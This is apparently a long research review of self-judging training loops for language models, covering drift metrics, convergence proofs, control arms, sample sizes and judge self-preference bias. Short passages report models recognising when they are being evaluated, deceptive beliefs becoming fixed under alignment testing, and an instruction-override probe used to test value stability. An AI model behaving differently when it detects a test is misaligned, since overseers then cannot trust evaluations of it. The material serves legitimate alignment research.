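The semantic part is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the old and new answers. The lexical part compares word frequencies, and the structural part compares features such as length and the use of lists. The distributional part measures how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the original group. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from 54 calibration observations that people labelled for drift, and stop the loop when the index exceeds 0.44.

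The index measures how much the text differs, which is a poor proxy for a change in values. "Take the gamble" and "don't take the gamble" differ by one word, so the advice could reverse while all four parts of the index stayed small. An answer on an unrelated subject would have a cosine similarity near zero, but the semantic part would then add only 0.19, less than half the threshold. On questions that test truthfulness, the average index was 0.354, below the threshold, yet separate rule checks found 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, giving the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

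Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge another limit that applies to every measure of distance from the initial model. If that model is already misaligned and never changes, its drift is zero.

### Starting from several places

The experimenter has to run a loop from more than one starting point to find out where it leads. Suppose one run starts with a risky share of 0.3 and another with 0.5, and after one round the shares are 0.35 and 0.45. The gap between them has halved, which looks like self-correction.

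Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, developed a way to work out where such runs are heading. They passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 model calls, with five random seeds each, and tracked properties such as toxicity and length. The models stayed frozen and only the texts changed, but the arithmetic also works for a trained value. The method fits a straight line that predicts the end value from the start value:

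$$\text{end} = I + s \cdot \text{start}, \qquad \text{fixed point} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

In the example, the slope *s* is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 and the intercept *I* is 0.2. The fixed point is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each round removes half of the remaining distance to it.

If the experimenter had named 0.1 as the right level before starting, this loop would fail. Both runs converge, but on 0.4, and the run that started at 0.3 has moved away from the target. Convergence and correctness therefore need separate tests, one of the slope and one of whether the fixed point is close enough to the target. The runs should also start on both sides of the target, and here both started above it. The simplest check on correctness is to start a run at 0.1, which on this line would move to 0.25 after one round.

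A slope above 1 means that the runs are moving apart. If starts at 0.4 and 0.6 lead to 0.3 and 0.7, the formula still gives a fixed point, 0.5, but the loop pushes values away from it. Two starts cannot show whether the relationship is curved, and a loop may pull some starts toward total caution and others toward recklessness, so five or more starts across the whole range are much safer.

Starting models with different values are fairly easy to make. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view among Democrats from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They measured each model's agreement with Democrats by dividing the number of its answers that matched the Democratic majority by the number that matched either party's majority. The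 scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

Liu and colleagues then trained every version further on fixed data, without a self-judging loop. A second stage of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could erase any starting preference. After DPO on evenly balanced data, the models stayed close to their starting preferences. The training method can therefore return a value to neutral, however the judge scores it.

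Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily prompting changes their answers. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models that ended up neutral after two stages of training, those that had been neutral all along switched their answers on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had first leaned toward one party switched on 5% to 7%. Ending each run with a similar prompt is worthwhile because a matching average score does not show that the loop has restored the original disposition.

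### Control arms

Several causes can change a value at once. The experimenter separates them by rerunning the loop with one part changed, using the same starting points and the same number of training examples where possible.

| Arm | Change to the loop | What a difference from the full loop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | The initial model does all the judging | The judge's own changes matter |
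| Random choice | A random draw replaces the judge's verdicts | The judge's preferences matter |
| Judge with the true answers | The judge scores by the target itself | The ordinary judge is holding the loop back |
| No judge | The model trains on all its answers | Selecting answers matters, including by luck |

The random-choice arm shows whether a recovery comes from the judge. If a displaced value returns to the middle just as fast when answers are picked at random, the judge isn't causing the recovery. The last arm suits loops that train by imitation but not DPO, which needs a preferred and a rejected answer. On average it should give the same result as random choice, so a gap between them shows how much chance moves the value when only two of every six answers are kept.

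No level of risk-taking is objectively correct, so the judge in the third arm applies the experimenter's target. *Value dynamics* replaced the ordinary judge with one that always preferred less risk, and this reversed a run in which the taste for risk had climbed almost to the top of the scale. This was a single experiment, but it showed that the training step was strong enough to bring the value down. For a target of 40%, a judge that always prefers caution would overshoot, so the third arm's judge would have to keep a mixture in which 40% of the answers are risky.

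Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, shows why it helps to have both a frozen judge and a judge with access to the truth. Sarr's outputs are sequences of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs and he can calculate true quality exactly. Over five seeds, average quality ended at 1.594 with a moving judge and 1.610 with a frozen one. It reached 2.214 when Sarr kept correcting the judge with the true scores, so the policy still had plenty of room to improve in the first two arms, which could not be seen by comparing those arms alone. The experiment uses no language and a made-up quality function, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a real model.

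### How many answers, rounds and seeds

Sampling noise limits how small a change these comparisons can detect. If a model takes the gamble about half the time and the experimenter collects *n* independent answers, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.25/*n*), or 0.05 with 100 answers. The difference between two such rounds has a standard error of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so a change smaller than about 0.14 can't be distinguished from chance.

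The experimenter needs about 770 answers per round to measure a change with a margin of error of 0.05. With that many, the test would detect a real change of exactly 0.05 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 answers per round.

Comparing gaps requires even more answers. In the displaced-start example, the gap between the runs shrank by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.10, but that figure depends on four measurements. With 100 answers in each, its margin of error is about 0.20, so the apparent halving could be noise. With 770 answers in each, the margin falls to 0.07. Starting the runs further apart also helps, because the same slope then produces a larger change in the gap.

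Noise can also look like recovery. Suppose the starting models' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the experimenter measures each model with 100 answers. The most extreme starting scores will be partly due to chance, so those models will tend to score closer to the average when measured again. A loop that changes nothing would then give a slope of about 0.8 on average instead of 1, which would look like a 20% pull toward the average. Using more answers for the starting measurements removes most of this error.

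These calculations assume independent answers, but ten answers to the same prompt usually resemble one another. Using the same held-out prompts in every round cancels much of this effect, though the result then applies mainly to those prompts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had only 12 questions for each trait. To allow for noise, they counted a trait as amplified only if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points above the seed model (the model first given the trait) on a 100-point scale. One such score is enough, so a run of 20 cycles has 17 chances to pass and a run of five has two. Anyone using a rule like this should compare runs of equal length.

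The number of rounds needed depends on how strong the pull is. If it halves the distance between two runs each round, runs that start 0.20 apart are only 0.05 apart after two rounds, and later rounds mostly show where they settle. If it removes a tenth of the distance each round, 59% remains after five rounds. Very short runs can also miss a late collapse like the one in the plain loop of Wang and colleagues. The experimenter should fix the number of rounds in advance, since stopping when the value looks right would bias the result.

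Collecting more answers from one run measures that run more precisely, but it doesn't show what the training procedure usually does. Roe and colleagues took runs in which a trait had grown during supervised fine-tuning and repeated each ten times with the same seed model and settings, changing only the later random seeds. Superstitious optimism grew again in none of its ten repeats, and sycophancy grew again in five of its ten. When they also retrained the seed model, neither result came back. In one set of *value dynamics* runs that differed only by seed, some values went up and others went down.

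A single run is one observation, however many answers the experimenter collects from it. If five runs show no drift, the loop could still drift in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. With ten such runs, the upper bound falls to 26%. On a fixed budget, running more seeds is often more useful than measuring one run very precisely.

### What the measurements can miss

The scorer is often a language model itself. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify stances, and Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score traits. Two members of the Bhatia team checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

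Scoring errors unrelated to training mostly make real changes look smaller. If a scorer labels 8% of risky answers as safe and 8% of safe answers as risky, a true change of 0.10 shows up as 0.084. Errors that depend on style are more dangerous, because loops change style. If a scorer tends to rate blunt answers as reckless, a model that is only becoming blunter will appear to be growing more reckless. People should check samples from both the first and last rounds, without knowing which is which.

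Some frontier models can also tell when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. A value that holds steady on obvious test prompts may therefore not hold in ordinary use.

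## What the convergence proof does and does not guarantee

Experiments on self-judging loops stop after a limited number of rounds, so a proof about where repeated rounds lead would be valuable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, and argue that repetition lets a loop overcome a poor starting model. Their theorem guarantees that the final model will be confident in its favourite answers, but not that people would prefer those answers.

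### The theorem

The judge in this theory does not read answers against a scoring prompt. The score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is simply the log-probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

In each round, the model writes two answers to each of *n* sampled prompts. A variant of DPO then fits the next model to the difference in score between the two answers, with the current model as the reference.

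Fu and colleagues describe the state of the loop with a single number, the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>*\*(*x*) is the exact answer the model is most likely to give to prompt *x*, and the average is over prompts. If the probability of that answer is 1 for every prompt, κ is 1. If it is always one half, κ is 2. Long answers make κ very large. If the model gives its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, κ is about 38,000.

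The first theorem concerns a single round. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which training fails is at least about

$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

where κ<sub>0</sub> belongs to the initial model and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. If κ<sub>0</sub> log|Π| is 1% of *n*, the failure rate is at least about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Failure means that the new model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Above one half, picking the likeliest token at every step always produces the favourite answer. Below it, an attractive first word can lead the model down a path from which it can't get back.

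The theorem's worst case is a problem that Fu and colleagues made deliberately hard. Most prompts have one obvious answer, and the rest have many almost equally likely answers with one slightly ahead. The theorem also needs a correction. As printed, it measures failure against the new model's own most likely answer, so a procedure that taught a model to give the same reply to every prompt would never fail. The proof measures failure against the initial model's most likely answer, and only that version holds for every procedure.

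The main theorem covers *T* rounds:

$$\Pr\nolimits_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\delta\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model's favourite has probability at most 1 − δ, or at most 90% when δ = 0.1. On the right, *c* is the minimum confidence, the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favourite on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up over all prompts and rounds. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors, including one that depends on the small probability that the bound fails.

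Only the second term in the brackets depends on the initial model, and it shrinks every round, by a factor of about 3.3 with 10,000 samples per round and *c* = 0.01. The rest is proportional to 1/√*n*.

### How the proof works

The proof first compares the new model with one that always gives the answer its predecessor scores highest. Any other answer scores at least γ lower, so if the new model's average score is close to the maximum, it must give the highest-scoring answer most of the time.

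The statistical argument limits how far the new model can fall short of the best score after training on *n* samples. The shortfall is at most of order √(κ/*n*), plus a smaller term from the penalty for moving away from the reference. κ is smaller when the predecessor gives its most probable response a higher probability, so a confident predecessor produces a more reliable successor. The successor's most probable response is at least as probable as its predecessor's was, so the same bound applies when the successor trains the next model.

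Fu and colleagues then turn this into a rule linking each κ to the one before:

$$\kappa_{t} \;\lesssim\; M + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}, \qquad M = 1 + \frac{1}{c}$$

*K* gets smaller as *n* grows, and the square root sharply reduces large values of κ. If *M* is 101 and *K* is 2, a κ of 10,000 falls to 301, 136 and 124 in successive rounds and settles at a fixed point of about 123. Near that point, each round leaves about an eleventh of the remaining distance, which matches the general rate of roughly 1/(1+√(*nc*)) for 10,000 samples and *c* = 0.01. Substituting the resulting bound on κ into the statistical argument for the last round gives the theorem.

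The first step of the proof is the most informative for studying values. It establishes that the successor is confident by showing that it puts high probability on its predecessor's most likely answer. On any prompt where the successor gives that answer more than half the probability, it is also the successor's most likely answer. So if the initial model's most likely answer to such a prompt is bad, the successor inherits it.

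### Two answers and one κ

The ideal version of the update makes this concrete. Each round raises the old probabilities to a power and rescales them:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+\eta}$$

The number η is the strength of the update. Fu and colleagues use β for this setting, but they define β in two opposite ways. In their objective, a larger β weakens the penalty for change, so η equals β. In their loss and proof, a larger β strengthens the penalty, so η equals 1/β.

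Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers and people prefer one of them. With η = 1, each round squares the odds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the preferred answer, first run | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Share of the preferred answer, second run | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| κ in both runs | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

The first run looks like successful alignment, and the second amplifies a flaw. Yet κ, the minimum confidence and the margin are the same in both, so any bound the theorem gives is the same too. An experimenter using displaced starts would see the difference in the first round, when the gap between the runs nearly doubles. The even split of 0.50 is a fixed point, but the loop pushes any other value away from it.

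In this idealised loop, the final level of a value depends on how many prompts the model starts out more likely to answer with the risky option, which can't be determined from the starting average. For example, two models might each choose the risky option 40% of the time on average. The first chooses it at that rate on every prompt, and repeated rounds take the rate to zero. The second chooses it 60% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Repeated rounds take those rates to 100% and zero, so its average rises to 50%.

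Wording also matters, because the reward applies to exact answers and not to their meaning. Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time, always in the same words, and complies 60% of the time in six different wordings, each with a 10% chance. The refusal is then its most likely single answer, and with η = 1 its share rises to 73% after one round and 98% after two. This loop would favour stock phrases over tendencies that the model expresses in many ways.

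### What the assumptions leave to prove

Fu and colleagues see the early rounds as a period of stabilisation, "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", in which the model becomes consistent with itself. This gives later rounds a stable basis for learning efficiently from samples. They argue that this stabilisation protects the loop from collapse, including the kind in which a flawed initial model amplifies its own biases. They also note that self-rewarding experiments tend to show large early gains followed by a plateau, as their formula suggests.

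The first part of this case is reasonable, since a model that spreads its probability over thousands of answers gives a weak training signal. But consistency doesn't depend on which answer is most probable. The second run in the table has the same κ, minimum confidence and margin as the first, yet it amplifies a flaw, and a stronger update would only amplify it faster. In the stage of efficient learning, the theorem still measures success by the model's confidence in its most probable answer, so "learning" there means producing that answer reliably.

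The assumptions also undercut the claim about poor starting models. The minimum confidence *c* applies to every model in the sequence, including the initial one, so κ can never exceed 1/*c*. With *c* = 0.01, κ starts at 100 or less, so it can't fall from 10,000 as in the earlier example. Even the fixed point of 123 is above that limit.

The same problem affects the main theorem. Because κ<sub>0</sub> is at most 1/*c*, the term for the initial model is never larger than the term beside it, even after one round. Any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for how many rounds it takes to make the starting model's influence negligible:

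$$T \gtrsim \frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}$$

Since *c*κ<sub>0</sub> is at most 1, the answer is at most zero. Measuring *c* only from the first trained model onward would avoid this, but that requires assuming that one round can turn a diffuse model into a confident one, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to explain.

The margin γ raises a similar difficulty. Fu and colleagues argue that exact ties between answers are so rare that they can be ignored. Without ties, the gap on any one prompt is positive, but γ is the smallest gap over all prompts and rounds, so it can still be tiny. The bound grows as γ shrinks.

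The bound is weaker still with realistic amounts of data and response lengths. Yuan and colleagues trained their second model on 3,964 pairs. If a model's favourite responses were 100 tokens long and it gave each token a probability of 0.9, *c* would be about 1 in 38,000. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the formula without its hidden constants gives an upper bound of 6 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

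The theorem also requires β to be no more than about 1/√*n*. Under the proof's convention, this makes η at least about √*n*, or 63 for a round of 3,964 pairs. An update that strong would turn a 60/40 split into near certainty in one round, so the theorem covers much larger updates than those in the gradual training it is meant to explain. If β meant what it means in the objective, η would be at most about 1/63, and one round would move 0.60 only to about 0.602.

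The theorem covers loops that reward the model's own confidence, and its largest gap is that it applies to loops with a prompted judge at most by analogy. A judge with a scoring prompt, like that of Yuan and colleagues, can give a high score to an answer the model rarely writes, whereas under a likelihood reward a minority answer can win only through sampling error. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that extending their guarantees to full-scale language models remains an open problem. Their worked application is to a much simpler class of models.

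### When the likeliest answer is the right one

Rewarding a model for answers to which it assigns high probability sometimes improves it, because its most probable answer is often correct. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this process sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They reason that training a model on its own output can't give it new information, but that the model may already contain information that rarely appears in its answers. Calculating the probability of a given answer takes little computation, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. Sharpening does this search during training, so that the model later gives the answer directly.

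Fu and colleagues built on this theory, and κ is what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues studied a single round and proved that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. They also proved that a simple method nearly achieves the best possible rate. The method draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on it.

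The researchers tested the idea on seven models and six sets of tasks, mainly mathematics, logic and science. For each question they drew 50 answers and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. In every combination of model and task, this was more accurate than taking one answer at random, and correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. The researchers also trained models on the selected answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy at the best point in training was 19% higher, in relative terms, than the original model achieved by picking the most probable token at each step on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 2% higher on school mathematics.

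Drawing more answers sometimes made the results worse, and Huang and colleagues found two causes. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases, the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer. This second problem resembles the stock refusal, since both come from rewarding whatever is easiest to predict.

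A single round raises probabilities to the power 1 + η, so three rounds with η = 1 raise them to the eighth power. Researchers call the result a power distribution, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to connect self-rewarded training with methods that only change how a model samples its answers. The strongest evidence comes from *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which found that sampling approximately from a base model's power distribution, with no further training, matched a leading form of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

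Later work suggests that the power distribution itself may not be the source of the gains from power sampling. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the distribution much more closely than the sampling methods do. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that the sampling methods work by finding answers the model already considers likely, and that matching the distribution closely adds little. This casts doubt on how much the proof explains, because the theorem's ideal update is an exact power distribution.

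Pushing confidence further can also do harm. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that training on internal feedback first improved performance and then reduced it. The models went from overanalysing to overconfidence, with shallow reasoning and far fewer transitional words. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that continued training for self-certainty can raise confidence while accuracy falls. In both cases κ could keep improving while performance declined.

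*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives two conditions for confidence to be informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the task. Mathematics often meets the second condition, probably because correct solutions agree on an answer while incorrect ones reach many different answers. A taste for risk probably does not work the same way. The model's most likely answer to a question about risk reflects whatever earlier training made common, and no fact about gambling would move it toward the level of risk people want.

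### Replacing confidence with a separate judge

The outcome changes if the judge's preferences don't come from the model's own probabilities. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop based on image generators. In each round, a generator makes sets of *K* pictures, users pick one from each set with a probability that rises with its reward, and the next generator trains only on the chosen pictures. When *K* is very large, each round has the effect of one ideal pass of RLHF with the penalty constant β set to 1. If the reward *r* never changes, *t* rounds are equivalent to a single pass with β = 1/*t*, so the penalty for moving away from the initial model shrinks with every round.

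Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, so the loop improves fastest when the candidates differ most in reward. The variance eventually vanishes, leaving only the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could produce, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

With a frozen judge, the outcome no longer depends on which of the two answers began ahead. If the judge rates the preferred answer one point higher, that answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in one run, and from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in another. The initial model still matters in one way, because an answer that starts with zero probability can never appear.

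The loop will optimise whatever the judge rewards, including things nobody meant to reward. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator ended up making mostly planes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, the proportions of the classes became more and more unequal, even though this reward favoured no particular class by design. The classifier was presumably more confident about some classes than others, and the loop amplified those differences.

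Adding real data kept the proportions nearly even while the reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift from the reference if real or reference data makes up enough of the mix. With two candidates per choice and curated outputs making up a third of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds 0.69.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the users' preferences shift after each round toward what the generator now produces. This resembles a self-judging loop more closely than a fixed judge does, although the judges are people. Without reference data, any single output can become a stable end point if it differs from the others in the features users care about. If an output has a large enough lead in both the generator and the users' preferences, the generator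 ends up producing only that output and the preferences settle on it. When reference data makes up a large enough share of every round, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, the generator began with about 10% planes. With users who initially preferred planes, it produced more than 95% planes by round 20, and users who preferred cats pushed it toward cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the remaining distance each round, so the judge barely changed, and these runs provide little evidence about what happens when the generator and judge both change quickly. The paper also reports the same lock-in when preferences moved at other speeds.

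When real pictures made up 90% of each training batch, both runs stayed close to an even mix. With the experiment's settings, the theorem would guarantee a single end point only if curated outputs made up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment therefore suggests that anchoring works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least over 20 rounds.

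### What a judge would need

Training converges to human preferences only if the judge ranks the answers people prefer highest and the policy's drift does not change that ranking. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models retrained on outputs that a verifier has filtered. Filtering helps in the short term, but the model eventually converges on the verifier's own knowledge, and a biased verifier steers it away from the truth. Adding a little real data may not make up for a bad judge. It failed to protect the generator in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where some users deliberately chose the wrong outputs.

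A frozen judge that meets these conditions can still overshoot. If it always rates one answer higher, training pushes the model toward giving that answer 100% of the time, which is right only when people always want the same answer. To bring the risky option to a target share of 40% and keep it there, the judge has to favor that option when its share is below 40% and the other option when it is above.

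Such a judge could rate the risky answer higher by 2 × (0.4 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's current share of risky answers. If each round multiplies the odds of that answer by *e* raised to this difference, a policy starting at 0.60 moves to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, and one starting at 0.20 moves to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.36. Both approach 0.40, which is the two-sided recovery that would count as self-correction. This judge moves, but against the policy's drift, not along with it. It also needs the target and an estimate of how the policy behaves across many answers, which a judge scoring one answer at a time doesn't have.

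## Forecasting where a value goes from what the judge picks

When a loop trains a model on selected answers, the judge can move a value only by picking some answers over others. In a five-week project on small models that leaned toward gambles or insecure code, a judge kept two of every six answers for training. The experiments varied the judge and the source of the candidate answers, and also tested whether the judge's first picks can forecast the rest of a run.

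The forecast applies two equations from the study of evolution to measurements from the first round. It predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

### Answers as a breeding population

Suppose a farmer breeds only the heaviest sheep in a flock. The selection differential is the gap between the average weight of the chosen sheep and that of the whole flock. Under the breeder's equation, the next generation's average shifts by this gap multiplied by the fraction of it that lambs inherit. If the chosen sheep are 10 kilos heavier than average and lambs inherit 40% of the difference, the next generation will be 4 kilos heavier on average.

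The Price equation is more general and applies to anything that leaves copies. It splits the change in a trait's population average into two parts. The first comes from some members leaving more copies than others, and equals the covariance between a member's trait value and its relative number of copies. The second comes from copies that differ from their originals.

In the Price equation for this loop, the candidate answers are the population, and an answer reproduces if the judge keeps it. The second term is any change in the value that occurs when the model learns from the kept answers. The project assumed this change is zero on average, so the model's value in the next round should equal the average value of the kept answers.

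To forecast that average, the researcher measured two quantities, spread and agreement, among the six candidates for each prompt and averaged each over prompts. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' values. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those values. If an answer's judge score is one standard deviation above the pool's average, its value will on average exceed the pool's average value by spread times agreement.

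Keeping the top two of six means keeping answers that score about one standard deviation above average. If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of six lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, which averages 0.95. This number is called the selection intensity, and it is close enough to 1 that the formula can do without it:

$$\text{next value} \;\approx\; \text{pool mean} + \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

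Other loops would need their own factor. Keeping only the best of six gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the best three gives 0.70.

If a model chooses the risky option half the time on every prompt, the spread is 0.50, using the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a yes/no value with share *p*. An agreement of 0.2 is a weak preference, with the judge picking a risky answer over a safe one about 61% of the time. At that agreement, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first round, then to 0.70 and 0.79 in the next two. Each step is smaller than the last because the spread shrinks as the answers become more alike. The forecast fails near 0 and 1. With agreement fixed at 0.2, it would put the share slightly above 1 in the seventh round.

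Only the spread within a prompt counts. A model that always gambles on half its prompts and never on the other half also averages 0.50, but its six answers to any one prompt are the same. The spread within each prompt is zero, so no judge that picks among those answers can change how often the model gambles.

### How good the forecasts were

The project tested the one-round rule on 340 rounds. The average value of the kept answers predicted the next measured value with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a prediction of no change. The improvement is modest, and some of the remaining error is probably noise in measuring the value.

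The product of spread and agreement also accounted for 80% of the variation in the gap between the kept answers and the pool, over 367 rounds. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the judge's scores determine both the agreement and which answers it keeps.

Forecasting a whole run is much harder, because the researcher kept the first round's spread and agreement fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The average error was 0.100 one round ahead and 0.130 four rounds ahead. Assuming no change gave errors of 0.31 and 0.43 over the same distances, so the values moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off. But that is a weak baseline for runs designed to move a value, and a stronger one would assume that each run continues in the direction of its first step.

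The researcher then added random noise at three points: when measuring the value, when the judge picks, and when the model trains. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run against 1.20), and their final values had a similar standard deviation (0.387 against 0.370). Some of this similarity is expected, because the researcher set the size of the noise from the errors in the data. Values spread evenly over the scale would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so many of the real runs must have ended near one end of the scale or the other. Of the real final values, 89% fell inside bands meant to hold 80%.

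### When agreement changes

Most of the remaining error came from agreement changing during a run. Agreement depends on both the judge and the current answers, so it can change even if the judge is frozen. Suppose a judge picks shorter answers, and in the first round the risky answers are shorter. Agreement with risk is positive, and the share of risky answers rises. If training also makes the safe answers shorter, the judge may stop favouring risky answers or begin to favour safe ones. Such changes explain why some values rose and others fell in the runs that differed only by random seed, and a forecast from the first round can't anticipate them.

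Chance affects the outcome even when selection closely tracks a model's true value. Eicher (2026) simulated model populations evolving under alignment testing. Even when test scores correlated at 0.8 with true value, the deceptive beliefs that became fixed in the population still varied.

The researcher also tried to alter runs by changing the spread and the agreement directly. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the original base model to the pool restored the spread, and the judge's agreement then moved the value again. The switch to a judge that always preferred less risk set agreement to −1, which reversed a run.

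The second remedy depends on timing. Suppose a model gambles 90% of the time on every prompt, and the judge always keeps the two safest of six answers. All six answers are gambles in 53% of pools, and 71% of the kept answers are gambles. In the next round, that share falls to about 28%, because most pools now contain several safe answers. If the model had reached 100%, the same judge could not have lowered the share without new candidates from elsewhere.

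Each intervention was a single experiment, so together they show only that changing either quantity could plausibly steer the value. The whole project used short loops, two small model families and only two values, and it always trained the model to imitate the kept answers. DPO can push a model beyond any answer in the pool, so under DPO there is no reason to expect the next value to equal the kept average.

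### Judges and their own style

A judge's picks can closely match a value that plays no part in how it chooses. If it favors confident prose and the risky answers sound more confident, it will pick risky answers more often. Researchers have mostly studied one source of this kind of bias, judges' tendency to favor text like their own.

In a self-judging loop, the judge or an earlier copy of it usually wrote all the candidates, so a preference for its own authorship wouldn't help it choose between them. A preference for its own usual style would still rank the most typical answers highest. That could keep a cautious model cautious or make a bold model bolder. Authorship itself matters when the pool also contains answers from other models, as in the run where base-model answers restored the spread.

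Current models rank their own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

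All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same, 1.26 places, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without scoring criteria. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions, so they were probably responding to features of the text, such as style or formatting, and not to a name. The study measures disagreement with other AI judges because the physicians' review is incomplete, so a judge that was right when the other seven were wrong would look biased.

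Other ways of measuring give very different results. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside AI judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 models, they counted how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary third-party answer in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a judge will favour its own style, and two loops that differ only in the model could be biased in opposite directions.

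### Bias or shared mistakes

A judge may also choose its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Strong models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right. Judges did this less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

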